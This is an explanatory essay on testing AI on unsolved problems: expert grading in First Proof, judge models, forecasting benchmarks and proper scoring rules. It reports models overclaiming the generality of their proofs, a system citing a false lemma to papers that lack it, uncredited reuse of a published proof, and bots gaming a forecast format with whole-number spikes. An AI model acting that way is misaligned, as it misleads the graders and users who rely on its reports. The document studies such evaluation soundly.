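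Judges also recorded overclaiming, which means presenting an argument as more complete, general or thoroughly checked than it is. A model overclaims if it tests a formula on a few cases and then states that it always holds, or if it presents a result as unconditional when it relies on an unproved assumption. This is similar to what an "unknown" key is supposed to measure, except that a model can do well without withholding an answer. It can prove a special case, say that the rest is open, and get credit for the progress without being marked for overclaiming.

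The judges also disagreed about how often models overclaimed. GPT-5.6 Sol found overclaiming in 30% of GLM-5.3-Flash's submissions, while GLM-5.3, a model from the same family as GLM-5.3-Flash, found it in 93%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 100%, but that covers only the 18 of 82 submissions for which the record shows a clear verdict. According to all four judges, though, OpenAI's two models overclaimed in at most 10% of the submissions with a verdict, and every other model did so in at least 15%. Three of the judges came from OpenAI's competitors, so favouritism is unlikely to explain this result.

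### First Proof and its sealed answers

Experts can check arguments that judge models get wrong, and their job is easier if they already know the answer. First Proof, a series of tests by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, takes its problems from mathematicians who have solved them during their own research but haven't published the solutions. This gives the expert graders a proof to consult on problems that are effectively open for the models.

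In a trial in February 2026, anyone could try the problems, and nobody formally graded the results. OpenAI used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts for some of its entries (OpenAI, *First Proof submissions*), which makes it hard to tell how much of the success was the model's own. For the June round, the organisers ran every system themselves, without human help, and tested only publicly available models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes the June round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

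In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the problem writers kept the answers secret by agreeing not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that retained no data. They used that service to try several strong models on each problem, for up to 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems whose solutions turned out to follow quickly from published work, and the models failed on all ten that remained. The final set was therefore harder for AI than a typical sample of such problems.

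Four systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them, with two or three referees for each solution. They knew the systems only by code names. They graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection, and the top two grades counted as passes. Revisions were minor if a specialist could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. This is more lenient than OpenProblemBench, whose judges were not allowed to fill in missing steps.

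Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It has GPT-5.5 Pro answer a question, then has other models check and improve the answer. Castelvecchi reports a score of six for ProofCouncil. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports six or seven, and four or five for GPT-5.5 Pro alone, because some solutions were on the borderline between minor and major revisions. Expert grading is more reliable than a judge model, but on a ten-problem test one borderline verdict still changes the score by ten percentage points.

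The reports show that specialists can recognize valid results that differ from the sealed answer. One problem was to find the values of a probability $p$ for which a certain inequality about weighted sums always holds. The authors' sealed solution proved the inequality for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil missed that result, but it proved the inequality for $p = 1/k$ for every positive whole number $k$, and for $p = 2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for nearly all values above 1/3. The $2/k$ case appeared to be new, and all three referees passed ProofCouncil's solution. A grader who only compared it with the sealed answer might well have failed it.

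Another system's solution to the same problem relied on a false lemma, which it attributed to published papers that don't seem to contain it. The referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma and rejected the solution. They also found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones. A judge model that rewards careful-looking work could easily miss these gaps.

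Specialists can also recognise a borrowed idea. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that had taken Schwartz about four years of intermittent work to solve. Three systems passed by adapting Schwartz's published proof, and some copied its terminology and even its labels. One reviewer, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking" that one solution cited two older papers but not Schwartz's. The solutions passed because the mathematics was correct, but they were not discoveries. On a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, by contrast, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a new approach.

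The sealed answers make First Proof an imperfect substitute for a test on open questions. One system tried to prove that a certain mathematical structure couldn't exist. The referees could tell at once that this was wrong because the authors had already constructed one. On a question that nobody had answered, they would have had to find the faulty step. Each problem also had to have a human proof of at most eight pages, so the test gives little evidence about problems that need a long argument.

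### A penalty for wrong proofs

In October, First Proof began to penalise wrong answers. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a system that declined to answer, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A model can therefore score higher by admitting that it has no proof than by submitting a wrong one, and highest by finding a correct one. An answer key of "unknown" rewards a model only for admitting that it has no answer.

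First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes how five systems did on ten problems. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine. Astra alone solved seven, and a system called MerLean solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Humanize, which uses the freely downloadable Kimi K3, solved none, and all of its submissions contained major errors. Every problem had at least one correct solution, so the next round will need harder problems to show what the best systems can't do.

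Referees scored exposition and citation of earlier work separately from correctness. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. These scores help a mathematician judge whether an AI's proof is fit to publish, and neither a verifier nor Lean could have provided them.

### What expert time costs

First Proof (2026) reports that Astra's ten solutions in October cost $36 to produce, or $3.60 each. Thirty reviewers then spent two days on the 45 solutions that the five systems submitted, or about 1.3 days of one reviewer's time per solution. A mathematician's day costs far more than $3.60, so reviewing a proof is now much more expensive than generating one. Two days is also fast, since Howlett says that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Williams calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task", and First Proof pays its referees.

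The work also can't be reused for long, because First Proof publishes the problems and solutions after each round and later models can learn them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system on the October problems after the results came out. It used a language model to compare the system's conclusions with the published answers, but this did not check the proofs. The organisers plan another round for January 2027, which will need new unpublished problems and more expert time.

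This is a good argument for using judge models to choose which answers experts read, even though they are too unreliable to use for scoring. Suppose again that 1% of answers are right. UQ's best judge would reduce the number of answers an expert reads for each right one from 100 to about 23. But three quarters of the right answers would never reach the expert, so a score that counts only confirmed answers would greatly understate how many right answers the models had given.

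UQ works in roughly this way. Nine models have produced about 4,500 answers to its questions, and 281 of these passed the pipeline. At First Proof's pace, one person would need more than 20 years to read all 4,500 answers and about a year and a half to read the 281. Many UQ answers are probably quicker to check than a research proof, but they cover subjects from topology to animal hearing, and no single panel could judge them all. The site instead invites volunteers, including the people who first asked the questions, to review the answers that pass.

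Too few people have reviewed the answers on UQ. The site lists 10 questions as solved by models, the same number as in the August 2025 paper. GPT-5 has the highest pass rate on the site, and 88 of its answers have passed the pipeline, but no human reviewer has confirmed any of them. If they are right as often as the answers that people checked for the paper, about ten of them are correct.

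## Asking for probabilities and waiting for the outcome

Events will settle a question about the future, so scoring the answer doesn't require expert reviewers. A tester can ask a model for a probability today, store it, and score it at resolution, when an event or ruling fixes the outcome. Researchers who favour this method would replace "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" with a question such as "Will the Riemann hypothesis be proved by 31 December 2026?"

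Their best argument is that a probability gives information that is lost when the answer key lists only "unknown". At the start of 2026, one model might have put the chance of a proof at 2% and another at 20%. Both could truthfully have answered "I don't know", and both would have received the same score. If they state probabilities, the tester can tell them apart, and neither has to overstate its confidence or withhold its estimate. The answer also can't be in any model's training data, because it doesn't exist yet.

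### Scores that reward honesty

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score. If a model states the probability $f$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$B = (f-o)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. The main alternative is the logarithmic score,

$$L = o\ln f + (1-o)\ln(1-f),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its best value is 0, and it falls as the forecast gets worse.

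Suppose a model believes that the event has probability $p$ but states $f$. By its own lights, its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model can't change the second term. The first is zero if $f = p$ and positive otherwise, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Reporting a different probability worsens the expected score by the square of the difference. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, the term used in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025). The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

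Some scores that look just as sensible reward a model for reporting a probability other than its own estimate. If the penalty is the distance $|f-o|$ between the forecast and the outcome, a model that estimates the probability as $p$ has an expected penalty of $p + f(1-2p)$, which is a straight line in $f$. A model that estimates 70% therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100%.

Here is how the two forecasts for the Riemann question do under both rules:

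| Forecast | Brier, if proved | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if proved | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |

The proof came on 20 November, so the 2% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.96 and the 20% forecast gets 0.64. A 0% forecast would have scored 1 under the Brier rule and minus infinity under the logarithmic rule. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe the logarithmic score as more sensitive to extreme errors.

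### Luck and skill

The 20% forecast scored better, but that doesn't mean whoever made it is the better forecaster. By the formula above, the two forecasts are equally good if the true chance was 11%, halfway between them. If the true chance was lower, the 2% forecast was better and scored worse only because of bad luck. We can't measure the true chance, because 2026 happens only once.

It takes a long run of questions to see which forecaster is right. Each time an event fails to happen, the 2% forecaster gains about 0.04 on the 20% forecaster, and each time one happens it loses about 0.32, so one surprise wipes out the gains from eight uneventful questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the forecasting tournaments that York's mathematics department runs for the big football championships, in which everyone gives probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each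 match. A World Cup provides dozens of results within weeks.

Open problems in mathematics give fewer results, and those results may share a cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters said this summer that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis) in 2026. A 5% forecast scores about 0.90 if the event happens. If the same forecasters had also given low odds on a hundred other conjectures, a single mistake about the pace of AI would have made many of those forecasts score badly together, so the hundred questions would amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Still, Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is hard to explain by luck.

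An outcome is even weaker evidence of how a model reached its forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Attempts with faulty research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. With only 30 questions, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but a correct forecast doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

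### "Will it be proved?" and "Is it true?"

The new Riemann question has a deadline because it asks about something different. Leaving aside the remote possibility that mathematics is inconsistent,

$$P(\text{proved by the deadline}) = P(\text{true}) \times P(\text{proved by the deadline} \mid \text{true}).$$

A model that assigned a 95% probability to the hypothesis being true, and a 2% probability to a proof in 2026 if it is true, should have given a 1.9% probability of a proof in 2026. A model that assigned 50% and 3.8% should have given the same answer. The two models would get the same score whatever happens, even though they differ widely on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

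If the year had ended without a proof, the question would have resolved "no" and we would have learned almost nothing about the zeta function. A disproof would also have resolved it "no". So this kind of test rewards judgment about mathematicians, AI companies and the difficulty of the problem, and a model can do well at it without any idea of how a proof would work.

A tester who wants a forecast of whether the hypothesis is true could ask "If someone settles the hypothesis by 2100, will it turn out to be true?" and cancel the question if nobody settles it by then. This restores the original question, but the tester may have to wait 74 years to score the answer.

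### Writing the rules

The wording "Proved by 31 December 2026" was clear enough because the proof came six weeks before the deadline. If Alpöge had released the proof on the evening of 31 December, with the checkers still running at midnight, the answer would have been "yes" under a rule that counts the release and "no" under a rule that requires a finished check. A rule that requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to have awarded its prize would give "no" even for the November proof, because the institute requires at least two years to pass after publication. Anyone who asks whether "AI" will solve the problem also has to decide in advance whether a proof by a mathematician and Claude together counts.

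Tournaments try to deal with this when they write the question. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked bots whether OpenAI would file a registration statement with the US securities regulator "before March 15, 2026". This wording specifies the event, where to check for it and the deadline. For the average US petrol price in April, Metaculus took the answer, $4.103 a gallon, from official energy statistics. Naming a source prevents disputes about which of several figures counts, although the source can be wrong.

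Some questions fail anyway, and the organisers annul them, so nobody gets a score. In that tournament Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%. Only 1 of those 30 was among the 100 questions that it also gave to professional human forecasters, and the other 29 were among the 227 given only to bots. Metaculus picked the 100 largely at random, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and somebody probably checked those 100 more carefully. Annulment may also favour overconfident forecasters. The gap in a rule often shows up when something happens that its author didn't foresee, so annulling may remove some of the surprises that would have exposed them.

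Deadlines also cause problems, because an organiser may not notice right away that an event has happened. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) distinguishes the date Metaculus recorded a resolution from the date of the earlier event and from the "retroactive close date". Closing a question retroactively stops people from earning points for forecasts they made after the news was out.

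Even a well-written question can reward the wrong skill. Metaculus once asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month and let forecasters spread their probability over a continuous range. Some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers, producing a curve with a spike at each one, and scored higher because deliveries are always whole numbers. People couldn't do the same because they had to draw their curves by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format with separate whole-number outcomes.

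### Questions that resolve early

When questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, publishing scores as they arrive can over-represent "yes" outcomes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question from 12 December 2023 on whether SpaceX would launch and return a spacecraft from orbit by June 2024. It resolved "yes" on 14 March, but a "no" would have had to wait for the deadline.

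For questions of the form "Will it happen by…?", the early results are all "yes". Suppose a tester asks about 100 open problems, each with a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2030. One model answers 10% every time, and another answers 90%. After a year, people have solved three of the problems. Scored on those three, the 10% model gets 0.81 and the 90% model gets 0.01, where lower is better. If people have solved ten problems by the deadline, the scores on the full set are 0.09 for the 10% model and 0.73 for the 90% model.

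The remedy is to wait until the deadline passes before scoring any of the batch. A tester can also ask about the state of something on a fixed day, such as whether a share price will be higher on 1 March than it is now, so that the answer is known on the same day whether it is "yes" or "no".

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, the best-known live test, uses many questions of this second type. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew its questions from nine sources. Four are markets or forecasting sites: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five are collections of data: ACLED on armed conflict and protests, DBnomics and FRED on economics, Yahoo! Finance, and Wikipedia. A program uses the data to fill in question templates, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

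In ForecastBench's original design, models received 1,000 questions every two weeks and had 24 hours to answer, too little time for a person to do the work by hand. Half the questions combined two others, so a model also had to judge whether two events were related. For each dataset question, a model gave separate forecasts for 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days ahead. A market question needed only one forecast, and until it resolved, ForecastBench scored the model against the crowd's latest forecast.

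Models had to answer every question, since otherwise they could skip the hard ones. If a model gave no forecast on a dataset question, the organisers filled in 50%. On a market question, they filled in the crowd's forecast from the day the answers were due. Karger and colleagues admit that some people may find this too generous, and a model worse than the crowd would have gained by not answering. They chose the rule so that nobody could gain an advantage just by copying prices from the market websites.

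Separately from the bias towards "yes" described above, current scores mostly measure forecasts for the next three months, because few longer-range forecasts can be scored yet. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used 200 dataset questions from October and November 2025, which yielded only 591 of a possible 1,600 outcomes because only the 7-, 30- and 90-day dates had arrived.

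### Adjusting for difficulty

Two forecasters who answered different questions can't be ranked by their raw scores, because the term $p(1-p)$ in the honesty proof varies with the question. A perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.25 on coin tosses but about 0.02 on events with a 2% chance. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty explained 62% of the variation in scores.

ForecastBench adjusts for this. In outline, the adjustment splits forecaster $i$'s Brier score on question $j$ into a part for the forecaster, a part for the question, and noise:

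$$b_{ij} = a_i + d_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $d_j$ is high if forecasters generally did badly on question $j$, and a low $a_i$ indicates a good forecaster. If A averages 0.08 on questions whose difficulty averages 0.05, and B averages 0.18 on questions whose difficulty averages 0.20, then $a$ is 0.03 for A and −0.02 for B, so B is the better forecaster even though its raw score is more than twice as high.

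The method needs something to connect the two sets of questions, such as a forecaster who answered both. This connection is important for comparing AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's models are answering different ones.

In March 2026, ForecastBench also changed how it presents scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

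$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100%, and always saying 50% gives 50%. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9%. The index differs from the share of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time but has an index of 51%.

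The post first described the index as strictly proper, but two readers pointed out that it isn't. For a single question, the index depends only on the distance $|f-o|$. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58%, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70%. In a correction of 5 March, Kučinskas and colleagues showed that the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The leaderboard order didn't change, because the organisers average the Brier scores before converting them.

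Published figures from different dates still aren't comparable, so only the gap between two forecasters on the same day is very informative. The superforecasters have made no new forecasts since 2024, but their scores keep changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave their Brier score as 0.081 in October 2025, and by March it had risen to 0.086. Their index then fell from 70.6% to 69.3%, the figure that Lightning Rod, a company with its own forecasting model, quoted in July. These changes must come from newly resolved questions or from the adjustment.

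### Models and superforecasters

In 2024 superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model, but that gap has nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The comparison with the best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was around 0.15. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named competitor had done before, and 17 systems ranked above them on an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

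The institute had expected this later. In October 2025 it projected parity for late 2026, and in March it projected parity for May 2027. The two dates differ partly because a straight line through Brier Index figures reaches the human level at a different date from one through Brier scores.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a human score that hasn't been updated since 2024. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who said that, with several systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Both points are fair. The institute concedes that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for this autumn. Failing to find a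 difference also doesn't prove that the two are equal, particularly with p-values of 0.15. But luck in one round doesn't easily explain why so many systems from different companies are now so close.

Murphy's results raise a different doubt, about how much forecasting the test requires. Murphy compared leading systems with a program that contains no language model. The program repeats the market's price on market questions and uses how often similar events happened before on dataset questions. It scored 69.9% on the 400 questions from late 2025, against 70.8% for Cassi's system at the time, a difference that could easily be chance. (Murphy's own system did significantly better, but it answered after the events, with precautions against leaks.) Cassi's system had the market price in its prompt, and it scored 82.0% on the 200 market questions, while copying the price scored 81.5%.

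### Beating the market

Prophet Arena, another live test, uses betting markets as its baseline (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). It takes events from these markets and gives every model the same news reports and prices, so that differences in scores come from reasoning rather than search skill. The baseline forecast is the market price read as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 80 cents, the forecast is 80%.

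Market prices are a demanding standard that is easy to obtain and, unlike the superforecasters' forecasts, never goes out of date. But matching them shows very little about a model's forecasting ability, because the prices are in its prompt. By October 2025 the set had 1,367 resolved events containing 72,136 yes-or-no questions, about 53 per event, which means many of the results depend on one another. Yang and colleagues found that models updated on new information more slowly than the market did as resolution approached.

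Systems that match the superforecasters can still be less accurate than a heavily traded market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm, that matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price. But combining them with the price gave better forecasts than the price alone, so the system added information that the price didn't reflect. Chai and colleagues found a similar gap this autumn on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved between 31 August and 5 September. The market's Brier score was 0.134, their best agent's was 0.147, and GPT-5.5's was 0.205.

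They also used FutureX, which collects questions about upcoming events from 195 websites. Models give an answer instead of a probability, and it is marked right or wrong once the event has happened. Over three weeks of September 2026, Kimi-K2.6 gave exactly the right answer 84.65% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 79.72% and GPT-5.5 72.81%. Random answers would have scored 39.14%.

Marking only the answer is simple, but it ignores how confident each model was. On the Riemann question, the 2% model and the 20% model would both have answered "no", and FutureX's method would have marked both wrong. The scoring rule can also affect which model looks better. Kimi-K2.6 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on FutureX, but DeepSeek had the better Brier score on the Polymarket questions, 0.153 against 0.172. The questions also differed, so the scoring rule may not fully explain the change in ranking.

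### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares AI with people who answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids ForecastBench's frozen baseline. Each season, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer about 100 of the questions that the bots get. Their forecasts stay hidden from the bots. The ten best bots on the remaining questions form a team, and Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. If a yes-or-no question resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

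$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right).$$

Zero means that the teams did equally well. The table gives the average score per question for each season, as reported by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column converts it into the probability that the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, relative to the Pros:

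| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | no |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be noise, but a test of this size can't show who is ahead now. In spring, the bots trailed the Pros by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. With the same spread of scores, Metaculus would have needed around 800 questions to distinguish that gap from noise, and it had 99. A single question like the Riemann one could have reversed the order. If the bots had said 20% and the Pros 2%, a proof would have given the bots 230 points, enough to raise their average by 2.3 and put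 them ahead.

The best individuals are still human. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Bots do well against a wider field too. When de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, looked at the Metaculus Cup on 20 August, they held five of the top ten places, including first. (De Neufville works with one of the companies that make them.)

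Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster can expect its best average score by reporting the probabilities it believes. Prizes can weaken this incentive. A forecaster trying only to finish first among more than a hundred bots may do better by exaggerating, because a few bold forecasts that come true can put it ahead of more cautious rivals. Metaculus limits the role of luck by ranking bots on their total score over hundreds of questions.

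### Scores for models that nobody uses any more

The main drawback of this approach is the wait for outcomes. Metaculus's spring tournament ran from January to April, and some questions resolved in May. To compare models cleanly, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt and kept each one unchanged all season. The best of these used GPT-5.1. Outside competitors could upgrade during the season, and of the ten best who answered a survey afterwards, nine were using GPT-5.4. So the controlled comparison ranked models that the leading competitors had already replaced, and the competitors' scores may each cover several models.

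Questions that resolve quickly reduce the delay. ForecastBench publishes early rankings once 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after a system enters, and its main ranking after 50 days. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a smaller tournament that runs every two weeks. But a model that is good at forecasting next week's share prices may be poor at forecasting how a field of research will develop over five years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns generally about extrapolating from test scores to real forecasting, and the risk is greater when the test is made up of questions that resolve quickly.

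Delay is less of a problem for someone studying the field than for someone choosing a model. The Metaculus seasons still show how fast AI forecasting has improved, even though nobody would now use the bots of 2024. Delay is worse for developers who train on the scores, because outcomes often take weeks or months to arrive and then provide only a noisy signal, as Chai and colleagues note.

The wait is longest for questions about famous open problems, because their natural deadlines are years away. In 2024 ForecastBench asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for ten-year forecasts, which it can score in 2034.

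## Scoring forecasts before or without an outcome

Some researchers score forecasts before the outcome is known, by comparing them with other people's forecasts or by checking whether the forecasts contradict each other. They argue that a rough score now is more useful than an exact one in eight years, and that some forecasts can never be scored exactly. For example, nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a national mask mandate, because the country didn't have one.

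### Using the crowd as a stand-in

In the original design of ForecastBench by Karger and colleagues, a model's forecast on a question from a betting market or forecasting site gets a provisional score every night until the question resolves. The score is the squared difference between the model's forecast and the site's crowd forecast from the previous day. After resolution, the ordinary Brier score replaces it.

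Suppose that a site had asked whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and that its crowd said 5% in October. The 2% and 20% forecasts from the last section would have scored as follows (lower is better):

| Forecast | Provisional score in October | Final score after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0009 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.64 |

The 2% forecast looks far better until 20 November, and then the order reverses.

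Provisional scores still encourage honesty if the crowd is right on average. Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster believes, $f$ the one it states, and $c$ the crowd's later forecast. If the forecaster expects $c$ to average $p$, its expected score is

$$E\left[(f-c)^2\right] = (f-p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c),$$

which is lowest at $f = p$. But if it expects the crowd to be off by $b$ on average, its best provisional score comes from stating $p + b$. A model that knows that crowds underestimate AI progress therefore does best by underestimating it too.

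Karger and colleagues defend this scoring by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as resolution gets closer. The score also uses the latest crowd forecast, so a model's score improves if the crowd moves towards its forecast. If the crowd had moved to 40% in early November, the 20% forecast would have scored 0.04 and the 2% forecast 0.14. A tester can also try to correct the crowd forecast. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a proposal to average the forecasts and push the result towards 0% or 100%, which seems to bring it closer to the true chance.

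Some evidence suggests that provisional scores help identify skilled forecasters. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a study by Atanasov and colleagues that combined provisional scores with final scores for questions that had already resolved. In data from two past tournaments, the combination identified skilled forecasters better than final scores alone, mainly when few questions had resolved. But provisional scores predicted final scores very well in one dataset and barely at all in the other, and Lehmann notes that the study doesn't explain why.

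### Correcting for a stand-in's errors

If a stand-in answers "yes" or "no" and the tester knows how often it is wrong, a formula can cancel the average effect of its mistakes. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, let $e_1$ be the chance that the stand-in says "no" when the truth is "yes", and $e_0$ the chance that it says "yes" when the truth is "no". If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the forecast's ordinary scores for the outcomes "yes" and "no", the surrogate score is

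$$\frac{(1-e_0)S_1 - e_1 S_0}{1-e_1-e_0} \ \text{ if the stand-in says "yes"}, \qquad \frac{(1-e_1)S_0 - e_0 S_1}{1-e_1-e_0} \ \text{ if it says "no"}.$$

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the truth is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". With a stand-in for the truth that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, the surrogate score is −0.035 if the stand-in is "yes" and 0.715 if it is "no". If the truth is "yes", the forecast gets the first surrogate score 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, which averages to exactly 0.04.

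This method makes the scores noisier. The two possible scores for this forecast are now 0.75 apart instead of 0.60, and the gap widens as the stand-in gets worse. UQ's best judge rejected about 75% of right answers and passed 5.5% of wrong ones. If a tester used it to score models' confidence in their own answers, the two possible scores for each answer would be about five times as far apart as usual, and the tester would need a great many answers to average out the noise.

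Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. Their method counts how often one, two and three randomly chosen forecasters say "yes", and requires knowing only whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer. On seven sets of human judgments and a forecasting competition, its scores were close to those based on real outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied surrogate scoring to people's forecasts about scientific claims but, without the true answers, had little evidence of whether it had found the real experts.

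The estimate assumes that forecasters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 30 of 100 questions, but ten copies of one model all answer "yes" to the same 30 questions whose correct answer is "no". The copies agree perfectly and say "yes" at the right rate, so Liu and Chen's equations give an error rate of zero.

### Predicting another group's median

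Reciprocal scoring uses the forecasts of a skilled group as a stand-in for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that don't communicate, and reward each person for being close to the other team's median. If that median is 30% and the penalty is the squared difference from it, a forecast of 25% has a penalty of 0.0025 and a forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.09.

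Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same number for how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can match her only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

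A forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it, because the other team may not have it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This only partly answers the concern, because whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

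Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

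| Group | People | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes on central estimates (p = 0.40). It did slightly but significantly worse when forecasters also had to say how uncertain they were (p = 0.03). Forecasters scored by either method clearly beat the control group. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of recognised experts, whom they probably trusted more than themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two similar groups predict each other's forecasts.

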